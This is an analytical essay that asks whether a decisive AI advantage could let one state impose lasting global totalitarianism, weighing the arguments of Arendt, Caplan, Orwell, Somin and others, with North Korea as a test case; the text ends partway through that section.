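# Decisive AI advantage and the path from national to global totalitarianism

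## Totalitarian rule, decisive advantage and the argument that links them

A totalitarian regime is a dictatorship that tries to control all of social and private life as well as politics. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union under Stalin are the standard examples. No such regime has ever ruled the whole world, so each has faced outside pressures from countries it did not control. Foreign armies could invade it, richer rivals could outgrow it, unhappy subjects could try to leave, and those who stayed could hear that people elsewhere lived more freely.

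Some people who write about artificial intelligence worry that a big enough lead in AI could let one state escape all of these pressures at once. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, counts AI-enabled global totalitarianism among the technology's main dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours calls a regime of this kind "stable totalitarianism" if it stays in power for centuries or millennia. It thinks this outcome is unlikely, but not unlikely enough to dismiss.

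### Totalitarian regimes and other autocracies

An autocracy is any government that its people cannot vote out in free elections. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74% of the world's people living in the autocracies.

Totalitarian regimes are the extreme kind of nondemocratic regime, and they are rare. In *Modern Nondemocratic Regimes*, the political scientists Linz and Stepan looked at the 125 countries that were not established democracies between 1978 and 1987. Only nine got the worst possible score for political rights and civil liberties in every year, which is a crude but strict test of totalitarianism.

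What sets the extreme kind apart, on Linz and Stepan's account, is a combination of four things:

- **Pluralism.** The ruling party has destroyed or taken over nearly every independent organisation, including economic and social ones.
- **Ideology.** The rulers justify what they do by an elaborate doctrine that describes a utopia within reach.
- **Mobilisation.** People have to join the regime's organisations and show enthusiasm, and the regime frowns on private life as such.
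- **Leadership.** The leader rules without defined limits, and so unpredictably that even senior members of the party are not safe.

Linz had worked out the contrast between authoritarian and totalitarian rule in the 1960s, using Franco's Spain as the authoritarian case. An authoritarian ruler tolerates some groups that predate the regime, is guided more by a mentality than by a doctrine, seldom asks for mass enthusiasm, and exercises power in fairly predictable ways. Roughly speaking, people who keep out of politics are more likely to be left alone under an authoritarian government than under a totalitarian one.

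General indices of democracy do not measure this difference. Nord and colleagues place China and North Korea in their lowest group, but also Saudi Arabia. Their index combines the quality of elections with checks on the executive and civil liberties, so a very low score indicates a closed autocracy, whether or not the state is trying to remake private life.

Four regimes come up again and again in this debate:

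- Nazi Germany, which built a racial ideology into every institution it could reach and murdered Europe's Jews, lasted 12 years, from 1933 to 1945.
- The Soviet Union under Stalin, the regime of forced collective farms, labour camps and party purges, lasted about a quarter of a century, from the late 1920s to Stalin's death in 1953. Communist rule as a whole lasted 74 years, from 1917 to 1991 (80,000 Hours gives 79, which is a miscount).
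- Mao's China, which put the population through the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution, lasted 27 years, from 1949 to 1976. Mao's party still governs.
- North Korea has been under three generations of the Kim family since 1948, which makes 78 years so far.

These lengths depend heavily on which regimes and years one counts as totalitarian. The political theorist Hannah Arendt, who wrote the classic book on the subject, counted only Nazi rule after 1938 and Soviet rule from 1930. By her dating, Nazi totalitarianism lasted seven years. Linz and Stepan hold that Soviet-type regimes began to leave the totalitarian type after 1953, and they call the later phase "post-totalitarian". The party kept its monopoly of power, but much independent social activity returned. In Hungary in the 1980s, an underground quarterly had print runs of 20,000, which Linz and Stepan regard as impossible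 under totalitarian rule.

Two writers can agree on every historical fact and still disagree about whether Soviet totalitarianism lasted 74 years or 25, because they define totalitarianism differently. The difference matters later in this report because a regime can stop being totalitarian without losing power.

The blog essay *Is “totalitarianism” a thing?*, which quotes Arendt's dates, also questions whether the category is useful. It concludes that totalitarianism is not a recurring type of regime, and that Arendt in effect wrote an extended case study of two horrific examples. Linz and Stepan offer an answer by treating totalitarianism as an ideal type, a pure form that real governments approach more or less closely. That seems enough to keep the word, but any claim about how long totalitarian regimes "usually" last is still a generalisation from a handful of cases.

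### Decisive strategic advantage, unipolar outcomes and the singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes the definition, which is a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable" whoever has them "to achieve complete world domination". The definition concerns what the holder could do, so a state can have the advantage without conquering anyone.

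*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure rivals about its AI programme, includes the ability to sustain the position indefinitely in its definition of a decisive strategic advantage. Any state with a decisive advantage can then keep it indefinitely by definition, which assumes an answer to the hardest question in the subject, whether such an advantage would last. Bostrom's wording is better because it leaves that question open.

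A decisive strategic advantage is still a very high bar. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes two degrees of military superiority that AI might bring. With "subnuclear dominance", a state has, for example, far better drones or a cyberweapon that can suddenly wreck a rival's power grids and other infrastructure, but the rival can still answer with nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", the nuclear balance is gone and the leading state controls the rival's fate. Only a strategic monopoly amounts to a decisive strategic advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) likewise argues that advanced AI gives a decisive military advantage only if it undermines a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation.

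A unipolar outcome is a world in which one state holds a decisive strategic advantage and no rival or coalition can check it. In a multipolar outcome, several states can still resist one another. International relations scholars use "unipolarity" for a much weaker condition. Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, an article from the winter of 2011–12, calls the world after the Cold War unipolar because the United States was its only great power, with a military an order of magnitude stronger than any other. Yet nuclear-armed states, including North Korea, could still deter it. Monteiro also separates unipolarity from hegemony, in which the leading state controls the external behaviour of all the others, and from empire, in which the others are no longer legally equal states. Unipolarity describes how power is distributed and leaves open the leading state's strategy, which may even be disengagement.

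The same holds, at least in principle, for a state with the much greater lead that Bostrom has in mind. It could let other countries govern themselves, or give up its lead. In one scenario in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a state is the first to reach superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in all strategically important fields) and uses it to give everyone a roughly equal say over the future. Bostrom thinks human governments in particular may hesitate to use such an advantage. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports that people dislike staking everything they have on an even chance of doubling it.

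It is unclear whether any modern state has ever been in this position. In the comments under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, one reader proposed the United States in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to the Germans, and that losing a few cities would hardly have defeated it. This exchange was informal and speculative, so it proves little, but the second reader's point is a fair warning against equating a new weapon with a decisive advantage.

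Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines his other term, "singleton", as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that did little more than keep the peace, or a moral code that everybody adopted and enforced on everybody else.

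The two terms overlap, but either can apply without the other. A singleton can arise without any state ever holding a decisive strategic advantage, for example if countries agree to form a world government. And a state that could defeat every foreign army might still fall to a coup or revolt at home, in which case it had a decisive strategic advantage but was never a singleton. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) notes that the winner of an AI race might not remain stable internally.

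Neither term implies tyranny. The same paper quotes an earlier essay in which Amodei hopes that democracies might turn superiority in AI into a lasting lead, an "eternal 1991". A world led in that way by one democratic state would be unipolar, but the fear of global totalitarianism is about a different kind of unipolar world.

### The argument in five links

Bostrom's 2005 paper already contains the core of the argument. When a single state goes bad, competitors may overtake it, other states may invade or intervene, some of its people may emigrate, it may acquire foreign technology, and more flourishing societies may inspire reform or revolution. None of this could limit the damage done by a bad singleton, because there would be no other states. Bostrom adds that a singleton might be stable forever if surveillance and similar technologies also let it stop internal challenges.

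With AI as the cause, and one state as the actor, the argument is a chain:

1. A state gains a lead in AI.
2. The lead becomes decisive.
3. The state is totalitarian, or becomes so.
4. It uses its advantage to end the outside pressures.
5. The regime then lasts.

A lead of some size plainly exists. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, judged in July that China was behind, and knew it was behind, in foundation models (the large general-purpose systems that most AI products run on) and in the hardware to run them.

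Turning a lead into a decisive one is much harder. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, IAPS, a think tank on AI policy, argues that a country would not win just by reaching superintelligence a week before its rival, because the outcome depends on the gap between their capabilities. IAPS thinks a small gap could widen quickly once AI systems do the work of AI research, because better systems would then build better systems, a process called an intelligence explosion. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI can do has been growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. The paper argues that this could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade.

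If one country had most of that decade to itself, its advantage might well become decisive, either militarily or through what Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* calls economic dominance. But Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) includes the possibility that progress hits bottlenecks and competitors soon catch up. *The Manhattan Trap* also allows that AI could spread gradually through many economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, and leave the first country without a decisive military advantage.

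A state could gain a decisive advantage while still a democracy and become a dictatorship afterwards, perhaps because of the AI systems that gave it the advantage, though people tend to imagine an existing dictatorship winning the race. 80,000 Hours lists the democratic route as the "collapse of democracy", in which someone uses an advanced AI system to disempower rivals and undermine democratic institutions from within. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a small group that stages a coup in the leading country and then has obedient AI systems run the government and much of the economy. The dictatorship may also begin after the country takes the lead but before its advantage is decisive, since such a group would be better placed than an elected government to force through a bid for dominance.

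A country that is not a dictatorship today could therefore still become the one that imposes global totalitarianism. Nord and colleagues report that in 2025 the United States lost its standing as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years, mainly because power had moved from Congress to the presidency, though they find its elections largely unaffected so far. This is still very far from totalitarian rule by Linz and Stepan's four criteria, but it suggests that forecasts reaching decades ahead should not assume the leading state will keep its present system of government.

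The fourth link depends on what the dominant state wants as well as what it can do. It could end foreign competition by conquest or by compellence, which means using threats to make other states act. If it took over or controlled every other country, its people would have no freer society to flee to or admire. A totalitarian government might want all this, or it might be content with safety at home and obedience abroad on the few matters it cared about, in which case some of the outside pressures would survive.

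On the last link, defeating foreign rivals would remove only some of the causes that have ended dictatorships. 80,000 Hours groups these causes under external competition, internal resistance and the problem of succession. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, and changes in technology or society that favour new values. A world regime would face no foreign intervention, but its leaders would still age. To be fully entrenched, it would also have to be secure against its own subjects and successors. All five links have to hold, so the whole chain is less likely than its least likely link. 80,000 Hours puts the overall risk below 1%.

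### Must the regime be global, and would one state get that far?

Two questions about this chain are easy to confuse, but answering one does not answer the other. The first is whether a totalitarian regime must be global to last. This depends on how dictatorships survive and fall, and much of the evidence is historical. The second is how likely a unipolar outcome is, which depends on nuclear weapons, economic growth and how fast AI spreads between countries.

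People disagree about whether a totalitarian regime must be global to last. The economist Bryan Caplan and, on different grounds, Arendt hold that it must, because freer countries weaken it. Others think it could last in a single country that can deter invasion, close its borders and watch its people closely. A third view is that even a world regime would decay, because rivalries at the top, the deaths of leaders and slow changes in belief would weaken it without any foreign pressure.

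Which of these views is right determines how much the chance of a unipolar outcome matters. If Caplan is right, stopping any single state from gaining a decisive advantage would remove most of the risk of permanent totalitarian rule, though a world government formed by consent could still become totalitarian. If controlling one country is enough for permanent rule, a balance of power protects only the people outside that country. The regime would not have to lead in AI because, as 80,000 Hours points out, it could buy, copy or steal the technology after someone else had invented it. If all totalitarian regimes eventually decay, one that took over the whole world would be a catastrophe for everyone who lived under it, but it would not be permanent.

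## The case that totalitarian rule lasts only if it is worldwide

Hannah Arendt finished the first version of *The Origins of Totalitarianism* in the autumn of 1949, four years after the defeat of Nazi Germany and while Stalin still ruled the Soviet Union. She begins her account of totalitarian regimes in power with a problem that ordinary dictators do not have. A totalitarian movement claims to know the law of race or class that governs all human history, so its claims cover everyone on earth, but it takes power in only one country.

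### A fiction that cannot bear comparison

In the chapter "Totalitarianism in Power", Arendt gives the new rulers two conflicting tasks. They must turn the movement's picture of the world into everyday reality, and they must keep that reality from becoming stable. If it settled into a national way of life, the country would become one nation among many, each with its own laws and history. The mere existence of the others would then refute the claim that only one form of government is valid.

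She calls the movement's picture of the world "fictitious". The Nazis' fiction was a Jewish conspiracy that ruled the world, and Stalin's was a vast conspiracy of Trotsky's followers. Organising society around such a fiction keeps it alive far better than propaganda does. In Nazi Germany, people's careers depended on looking "Aryan" and their food rations on how many Jewish grandparents they had, so it made little sense to doubt the racial doctrine.

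A belief propped up in this way holds inside the country but is easily disproved abroad. People taught that only Moscow has a subway can learn otherwise by visiting Paris. Arendt's grimmest example is the Red Army, whose soldiers saw how people lived in Europe when they fought their way into it. By her account, the shock was so great that the regime could deal with it only by sending a large part of the occupation troops to camps or into exile.

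A totalitarian movement is less vulnerable before it takes power, because it can draw support from its followers' hatred of the status quo. It loses that support once it runs the country, and facts that leak in from abroad then threaten the regime more than hostile propaganda ever threatened the movement. Arendt therefore concludes that totalitarian regimes which do not pursue global rule "are only too likely to lose whatever power they have already seized".

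A regime can pursue world rule for a long time without achieving it, and the pursuit itself puts the regime in danger. Arendt says of totalitarian leaders that their own conspiracy "may eventually provoke the whole world into uniting against them". A totalitarian regime in one country therefore stagnates if it stops expanding and risks making enemies of everyone if it continues.

She also makes a stronger claim, that nobody can be totally and reliably dominated except under worldwide totalitarian conditions, but she partly retracts it later in the chapter. There she writes that total domination requires world rule in theory, but that the Nazi and Soviet regimes achieved it "almost to perfection" without world rule. They did so above all in the concentration camps, which they sealed off from the rest of the country much as they sealed off the country from the world. This concession is important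 because it means that isolation can replace conquest, at least for a while and on a limited scale.

Arendt's *Ideology and Terror*, a chapter she added to a later edition, gives another reason for the claim to global rule, one that does not depend on leaks. The supposed law of nature or history is meant to produce a new kind of mankind, and nothing in that aim limits it to one country or ends it after total victory. If the law demands the elimination of the unfit, the rulers must keep finding new categories of unfit people, so the killing would go on even if they ruled all humanity. Arendt holds that totalitarian rule needs global reach, but she therefore gives no assurance that global reach would be enough to make it stable.

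### The Soviet Union after Stalin

Stalin's death in 1953 tested this theory. The Soviet Union was far from ruling the world, and there were rich, free countries on the other side of the iron curtain. In a preface dated June 1966, Arendt concluded that totalitarian rule had ended in Russia with Stalin, as it had in Germany with Hitler.

As evidence of change after Stalin's death, Arendt notes that the new leaders broke up the police empire, closed most of the camps, stopped purging imaginary enemies, and demoted their rivals instead of shooting them. The Soviet army crushed the Hungarian revolt of 1956 bloodily, but without the mass deportations she would have expected from Stalin. Writers had no hidden manuscripts when he died, but a decade later a whole literature was circulating in manuscript. In February 1966 a court sentenced the writers Sinyavsky and Daniel to seven and five years of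 hard labour, respectively, for publishing abroad. Arendt thought this outrageous, but she also counted it as a sign of change, because the two men pleaded not guilty and people around the world heard what they had to say, whereas under Stalin they would have disappeared.

Her thesis was partly right. Totalitarian rule over part of the world did not last, as she had predicted, but the Communist Party did not lose "whatever power" it had seized. It went on governing for another 38 years, though the regime was no longer totalitarian.

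The preface also casts doubt on the theory's proposed cause, that outside reality gradually undermines the totalitarian fiction. It barely mentions news from abroad and deals mostly with Stalin's death and the struggle that followed. Arendt suspects that senior officials had panicked at the signs of another great purge, and that this panic may explain both the mysterious circumstances of his death and how quickly the leadership closed ranks. Officials who expected to be shot would have had a strong reason to end the terror, whatever they knew about life abroad. Arendt also thought that the country could relapse into totalitarianism from one day to the next, so she can hardly have believed that the free world's existence ruled it out.

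Her remarks on China show how misleading the evidence available at the time could be. She believed that there had been no massacres of innocent people after the early bloodshed, and she admitted that this restraint seemed to contradict some of the fears in her book. The famine of the Great Leap Forward had by then killed some 30 million people.

### The totalitarian dilemma

The economist Bryan Caplan reaches a similar conclusion by a different route in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (eds. Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. If by nature, there is little to fear in the long run. He admits that there are very few cases to judge from, and that the collapses in the Soviet bloc were linked, so they amount to about one data point. Still, he thinks these regimes could have lasted much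 longer.

He first looks at when the regimes softened, which was mostly when the leader changed. Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed Stalin, kept the structure of the state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. The men who removed Khrushchev stopped public discussion of the party's crimes but did not bring back mass murder. As that generation aged, reliable veterans of the Stalin years became hard to find, and in 1985 the leadership went to the 54-year-old Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms got out of control. In China, Deng Xiaoping won the power struggle after Mao's death and in effect returned farming to private hands.

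Caplan thinks the new leaders could have kept the old policies despite their failures, because the regimes "were most stable when their performance was worst". Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people to death, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. The new leaders changed the policies because they were no longer willing to accept the loss of lives and wealth.

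Caplan argues that they were unwilling because they had stopped believing. People in freer countries were plainly richer and happier, and senior officials were more likely than anyone else to see this for themselves. The regime could have cut off contact with other countries, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but Caplan thinks this "hermit" strategy works only for a few generations. Totalitarian economies are bad at innovation and have to borrow ideas from abroad. A regime that stops borrowing falls behind until its neighbours can remove it at little risk.

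The totalitarian dilemma arises because a regime survives by choosing successors who believe in it. As long as free countries exist, it must either expose those future leaders to ideas that weaken their belief or fall dangerously behind its rivals. Other autocracies face a much milder version of the problem. Many offer their people a reasonable standard of living, so contact with foreigners does less harm to morale.

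The step about lost belief is the weakest in Caplan's argument. It is plausible for Gorbachev's generation, but Caplan offers no direct evidence that Khrushchev or Deng changed course because of what they knew about life abroad, and he says himself that Khrushchev's turn was perhaps unforeseeable. Arendt gives another reason to doubt it. In her account, the leader's inner circle never believed the official doctrine. They treated it as a device for organising the masses and would change it whenever that was useful, but they did believe that good enough organisation can achieve anything. If she is right, those at the top had less faith to lose than Caplan supposes, although seeing a disorganised country grow richer every year might well have shaken their belief in organisation.

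### Ways out of the dilemma

The dilemma exists only because there are free countries, so a totalitarian world government would not face it. Its officials would have no better way of life to compare with their own, and it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone. Caplan even thinks stagnation would help, because "avoid all change" is an easy rule to follow, whereas a regime with competitors must work out which changes are safe.

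Lasting totalitarian rule does not strictly require a single world government. A world divided among a few totalitarian states, like the three superstates in Orwell's *1984*, would be nearly as stable, because each state would only have to keep up with other stagnant societies. Secession would endanger the rulers, because each new country might liberalise and make the others look bad. Caplan's condition for lasting totalitarian rule is therefore that no free country exists anywhere. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could meet this condition without annexing its neighbours if it kept every other country from becoming free.

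Caplan's argument that totalitarian rule must be worldwide to last holds only while the problem of succession remains unsolved. In a preview of his chapter, published by Econlib (2005), he named two great dangers. The political danger is movement towards world government, and the technological danger is anything that solves succession. The chapter's candidates for the second include brain scans that expose secret sceptics within the party, genetic screening for conformity, and drugs or treatments that keep the leader alive indefinitely. If one of these techniques worked well, a regime could let its officials study the outside world and still be sure of their loyalty. Caplan expects much less from better surveillance of ordinary people, since jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was already enough to keep the Soviet population afraid.

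Caplan was also sceptical that AI would lead to world rule. Bostrom's paper on the singleton had suggested that a breakthrough in something like AI or nanotechnology might let one country or bloc subjugate the rest. Caplan replied in a footnote that modern communications made it "highly implausible" that the first mover could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. He expected a world government to begin democratically or not at all, and to become totalitarian only later, if it ever did. So his case for fearing a totalitarian world state does not support the idea that AI would produce one. The footnote is short, however, and does not consider a technology that speeds up its own development, which is the main reason people now give for expecting a lasting lead.

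### A world government with no exit

The legal scholar Ilya Somin examines the democratic route in an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He favours free trade and nearly open borders, and opposes world government for much the same reasons. He sees three dangers in such a government, each less likely but more serious than the one before.

The most likely harm from a world state is a loss of diversity and competition. Governments now compete for investment and skilled workers, which gives them some reason to govern well, and they can copy whatever works elsewhere. Freer countries also set an example. Somin credits the West with helping to bring down communism in Eastern Europe, and thinks that democratisation in Spain and Portugal probably helped inspire it in Latin America. A federal constitution might preserve some of this variety within a world state, but he points out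 that central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have tended to gain power over time.

A world government would also end emigration, because there would be nowhere else to go. Somin values "foot voting", or choosing a government by moving, partly because a decision to move makes a real difference to a person's life, while one vote almost never changes an election. He allows that a world government might make it easier to move between regions, but many existing states restrict movement even within their own borders.

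The gravest danger is despotism. To show how small risks add up, Somin imagines a democratic world government with a 1% chance of falling to dictatorship in any given year, and says that this makes a 37% chance over a century. That is a slip, and correcting it strengthens his point. Multiplying 0.99 by itself a hundred times gives about 0.37, which is the chance that democracy survives the century. The chance that it falls is 63%:

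$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

The 1% figure is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that the risk never declines as the institutions age. Somin thinks the risk could easily be higher at first, because most of the world's people have little or no experience of stable democracy. In an earlier version of the argument, on the group blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he took some comfort from the fact that no totalitarian movement had ever seized power in an advanced, long-established democracy. He is less reassured in the later essay, where he cites the attempt to overturn the 2020 American election. Even so, he guesses that a world government would have far less than a 50% chance of turning totalitarian within its first century or two.

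His estimate is about governments that begin by consent, whereas a dictatorship that conquered the world would already be totalitarian. But the first two losses come from having a single government everywhere, so conquest would cause them just as surely as a treaty would.

### What world rule would remove

80,000 Hours names external competition, internal resistance and the succession problem as the three forces behind the fall of totalitarian regimes, and suggests that AI could help a dictator against all of them. How far would global reach alone protect a regime from these forces?

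A worldwide totalitarian government would end external competition, which destroyed the regimes of Hitler, Mussolini and the Khmer Rouge, for as long as the world stayed united. Secession could bring that competition back, since a province that broke away with part of the armed forces would become a foreign power. 80,000 Hours expects a dominant regime to guard against this by monitoring the technological progress of potential challengers.

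Internal resistance would be weaker but would not vanish. Rebels would have no refuge abroad, no foreign weapons or money, and no freer country to point to. But the regime would have to police all of humanity, including many people who remembered being independent. A reader who commented on the Econlib post also argued that a would-be world despot would have no external enemy to justify emergency powers. This is reasonable, but Arendt's account suggests that totalitarian rulers can manage without one. Both Hitler and Stalin kept naming new "objective enemies", categories of people whom they declared guilty regardless of what they had done, and the terror grew as real opposition disappeared.

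A totalitarian ruler of the whole world would face almost the same succession problem as a national one. According to Arendt, totalitarian rulers handle succession badly because preparing an heir means sharing the secrets of how the system works, and anyone who knows those secrets is a rival. Stalin responded by making the position of heir one of the most dangerous in the country. Caplan complains that the regimes could have tried much harder, for instance by considering only hardliners or by killing every suspected reformer, but a ruler who fears his own deputies has good reasons not to try.

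Under a world regime, successors could no longer compare their country with a free one. How much this would help the regime last depends on why successors soften. Caplan's later commentary on Orwell, Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, explains the softening without reference to foreign countries. A stable regime attracts cautious careerists, and after two generations they greatly outnumber the bloodthirsty believers who founded it. He thinks Gorbachev mostly fits this description. If careerism is the main cause, a world regime would soften for the same reason, and Caplan's later view undercuts his earlier one. AI might help prevent this if a ruler could instruct a system to go on enforcing the same goals after his death, as 80,000 Hours imagines, but a ruler of one country could give that instruction too.

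### To be totalitarian or to stay totalitarian

Arendt and Caplan both tie totalitarian rule to global reach, but in different ways. Arendt treats the aim of world rule as part of what makes a regime totalitarian. In her view, a government that gave up this aim and settled behind its borders would become an ordinary despotism, however cruel, and could last as long as despotisms do. Caplan holds that a regime can be fully totalitarian in one country with no ambitions abroad, but that its reach determines how long it stays totalitarian.

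Arendt and Caplan would probably agree about the Soviet Union after 1953. They might disagree about a closed and brutal state with no serious plan to rule the world, such as North Korea. In Caplan's terms, such a state is totalitarian but will not last, while by Arendt's standard it may not be totalitarian at all. Caplan's claim is more useful for thinking about the future because a totalitarian state that lasted for centuries beside free neighbours would refute it. Arendt could always reply that such a state had stopped being totalitarian, even if its people were no better off.

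### Filtering foreign information

Both arguments depend on the premise that a regime can be safe from the outside world only if no free countries remain. It would be easier for the regime to leave those countries alone and control what its people learn about them.

This objection is fairly strong against Arendt, since she says herself that a totalitarian regime's stability depends on isolating its fictitious world from the one outside. She also writes that the police units that followed the Red Army into Europe did not suffer the soldiers' shock, because their training had taught them contempt for all facts. If censorship can protect the population and training can protect the enforcers, the regime can manage leaks, at least until large numbers of its people travel.

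Caplan's argument is harder to get around in this way, because it concerns a few people at the top who have to study foreign science, judge the strength of foreign armies and decide what to copy. They need accurate information, and filtering their reports would bring back the stagnation that made the hermit strategy fail. It would also worsen an existing problem in totalitarian governments, which is that officials are afraid to pass on bad news. Caplan recalls that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade.

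A regime might still be able to separate useful knowledge from demoralising knowledge. Engineers can copy a foreign machine without learning how foreign engineers live. AI systems could make this separation easier by doing the research themselves, or by reading everything published abroad and passing on only the technical content, so that far fewer officials had to see the rest. If AI also made the country rich, comparison with its neighbours would demoralise its people less, as in prosperous autocracies today. People might still envy the neighbours' freedom, but Caplan's argument relies on differences in both wealth and freedom, and the difference in wealth would be gone.

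This seems to weaken Caplan's "must." While free countries exist, a totalitarian regime has to keep a few well-informed people loyal, and the fewer there are, the easier it is to watch or screen them. The regime cannot reduce their number to zero unless the rulers are willing to be deceived along with everyone else. Whoever controls the filter can see what it removes, and the next leader is likely to come from that small group.

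## The case that one well-defended country is enough

Caplan and Arendt hold that free countries are fatal to totalitarian rule in the long run. Other writers think a regime can survive alongside them indefinitely if it deters foreign intervention, suppresses resistance at home, and settles who will rule next. It can do all three within its own borders, so on this view a dictator might find world rule useful but would not need it.

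### Orwell's unconquerable states

George Orwell gave an early version of this view in *You and the Atom Bomb*, an article published in the British weekly *Tribune* ten weeks after the Americans bombed Nagasaki. He thought that despotism tends to flourish when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. Almost any country could produce muskets, and he credited them with the success of the American and French revolutions. Tanks and bombers favour whoever owns the factories. The atomic bomb looked like the extreme case, because only three or four countries seemed able to build it.

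Orwell thought the few states that had the bomb would probably agree tacitly never to use it against one another, and would threaten only people who could not retaliate. Many people expected bigger wars or the end of civilisation instead. In Orwell's account, each of these states would be unconquerable and in a permanent "cold war" with its neighbours. Large wars might end, but a "peace that is no peace" would follow. He took the geography from James Burnham's *The Managerial Revolution*, which foresaw three great empires, each ruled by a self-appointed oligarchy.

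Safety from conquest would also let a regime lie more freely. Orwell explained why in a wartime letter quoted in the Institute of Economic Affairs' *You do not exist* (2024). Hitler could say that the Jews had started the war, and if he survived, that would become official history, but he could not say that two and two are five, because his gunners needed the right answer. If the world settled into a few superstates that could not defeat one another, that check would disappear, and "two and two could become five if the fuehrer wished it".

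Orwell puts a fuller version in *1984* (published in 1949), in a forbidden book that the hero reads. Oceania, Eurasia and Eastasia are so evenly matched that no two of them could conquer the third. They fight constantly, but only over disputed land around the equator and the North Pole, with small numbers of specialists and few casualties. By fighting, the three regimes prop one another up "like three sheaves of corn". The war uses up goods that might otherwise make people comfortable and educated enough to question their rulers, and it keeps party members so fearful and full of hatred that handing all power to a small group seems natural. Ordinary citizens may not meet foreigners or learn foreign languages, because they would discover that foreigners are much like themselves.

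In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Part 4*, Caplan found it plausible that none of Orwell's three blocs could be conquered. One reader argued that two blocs together should be able to overpower the third, so all three would have to keep racing for better weapons until one got ahead. Another replied that the weaker ally would have good reason to change sides before the third bloc fell, because victory would leave it alone with the stronger one. That reply works only while nobody invents a decisive weapon. Orwell rules this out by supposing that science has almost stopped everywhere, a large assumption that poorly fits a world in which AI speeds up research.

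In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Part 6*, Caplan doubts that leaders reckless enough to start a nuclear war would be prudent enough to stop it. The superstates' leaders do stop, after some hundreds of bombs, because they see that a few more would end organised society. Caplan also rejects the idea that poverty keeps the population quiet. He argues that fear of a vicious foreign enemy keeps it quiet, and that a regime can have that fear without wasting its wealth.

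*Nineteen Eighty-Four* gives only limited support to the view that one well-defended country is enough. Its world has no single government, but its three superstates meet Caplan's condition that no free country exists anywhere, so none of them has to live beside a better society. If Eastasia became free and began to innovate, Oceania would face the same dilemma as the Soviet Union.

Orwell's 1945 article supports the one-country view better, even though he expected oligarchies everywhere when he wrote it. An atomic bomb protects its owner from invasion whether or not the neighbours are free.

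But a bomb deals only with invasion. In the forbidden book, Orwell lists four ways in which a ruling group can fall:

- Foreigners conquer it.
- It governs so badly that the masses revolt.
- It allows a strong and discontented middle group to form.
- It loses the confidence and the will to govern.

He calls revolt a merely theoretical danger, because people without "standards of comparison" never realise they are oppressed. A free neighbour provides that standard. He thinks the rulers' own state of mind ultimately decides the matter. Caplan agrees in another instalment for Econlib, where he says the Soviet Union would still exist if Gorbachev had been a self-confident Stalinist. He adds that Orwell overlooked power struggles within the ruling party, which could bring regime change without outside help.

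### Three requirements, country by country

Edson Reistad made the one-country view explicit in *The Front-Running Catastrophe*, a February 2026 draft in *Draft Amnesty 2026*, a collection of unfinished work on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Reistad starts with five threats to a regime and derives three requirements from them: deterrence, suppression and succession. The requirements involve the rest of the world only as something to keep out. In this account, emigration and the example of freer countries matter only if they feed resistance at home or change the minds of future leaders.

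Reistad then treats each country as a separate chance for a lasting dictatorship to form. If one regime fails to entrench itself, another may succeed, and no regime has to defeat the others first. More countries therefore make a lasting dictatorship somewhere more likely, whereas Caplan argues that having many independent countries is a protection. Both can be right, because Caplan is estimating the risk of a world dictatorship and Reistad the risk of a permanent one in any country.

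A dictatorship's chance of surviving depends partly on what happens to other dictatorships. They sell one another weapons and police equipment, and they can fall together, as the Soviet bloc did. A method of control that worked in one country would probably spread to others, and so might a successful revolt.

Reistad later summarised the draft's core claim in a forum comment: pervasive surveillance, autonomous weapons and AI-assisted internal security all need strictly weaker AI than human extinction through misaligned AI would. If so, the means of entrenchment could arrive well before superintelligence, and a regime might not need to lead in AI. The claim is most convincing for suppressing resistance. It is less so for deterrence, because a regime with weaker AI may have to deter rivals whose AI is much stronger. It also leaves succession unresolved, since none of the three technologies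 determines who takes over from a leader.

### North Korea as the test case

The Kim family has ruled North Korea for 78 years, longer than the Communists ruled Russia. For almost forty of those years, its rule has survived beside a democracy in the South, whose people share a language and often relatives with the North. Average income in the South is now close to thirty times that in the North.

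North Korea's regime had no deterrent of its own at first. In the autumn of 1950 American-led forces overran most of the country, and the regime survived because China sent an army. For decades afterwards it relied on its alliances with China and the Soviet Union, and on artillery within range of Seoul. It didn't test a nuclear device until 2006. In early 2025, outside analysts estimated that it had about 50 warheads.

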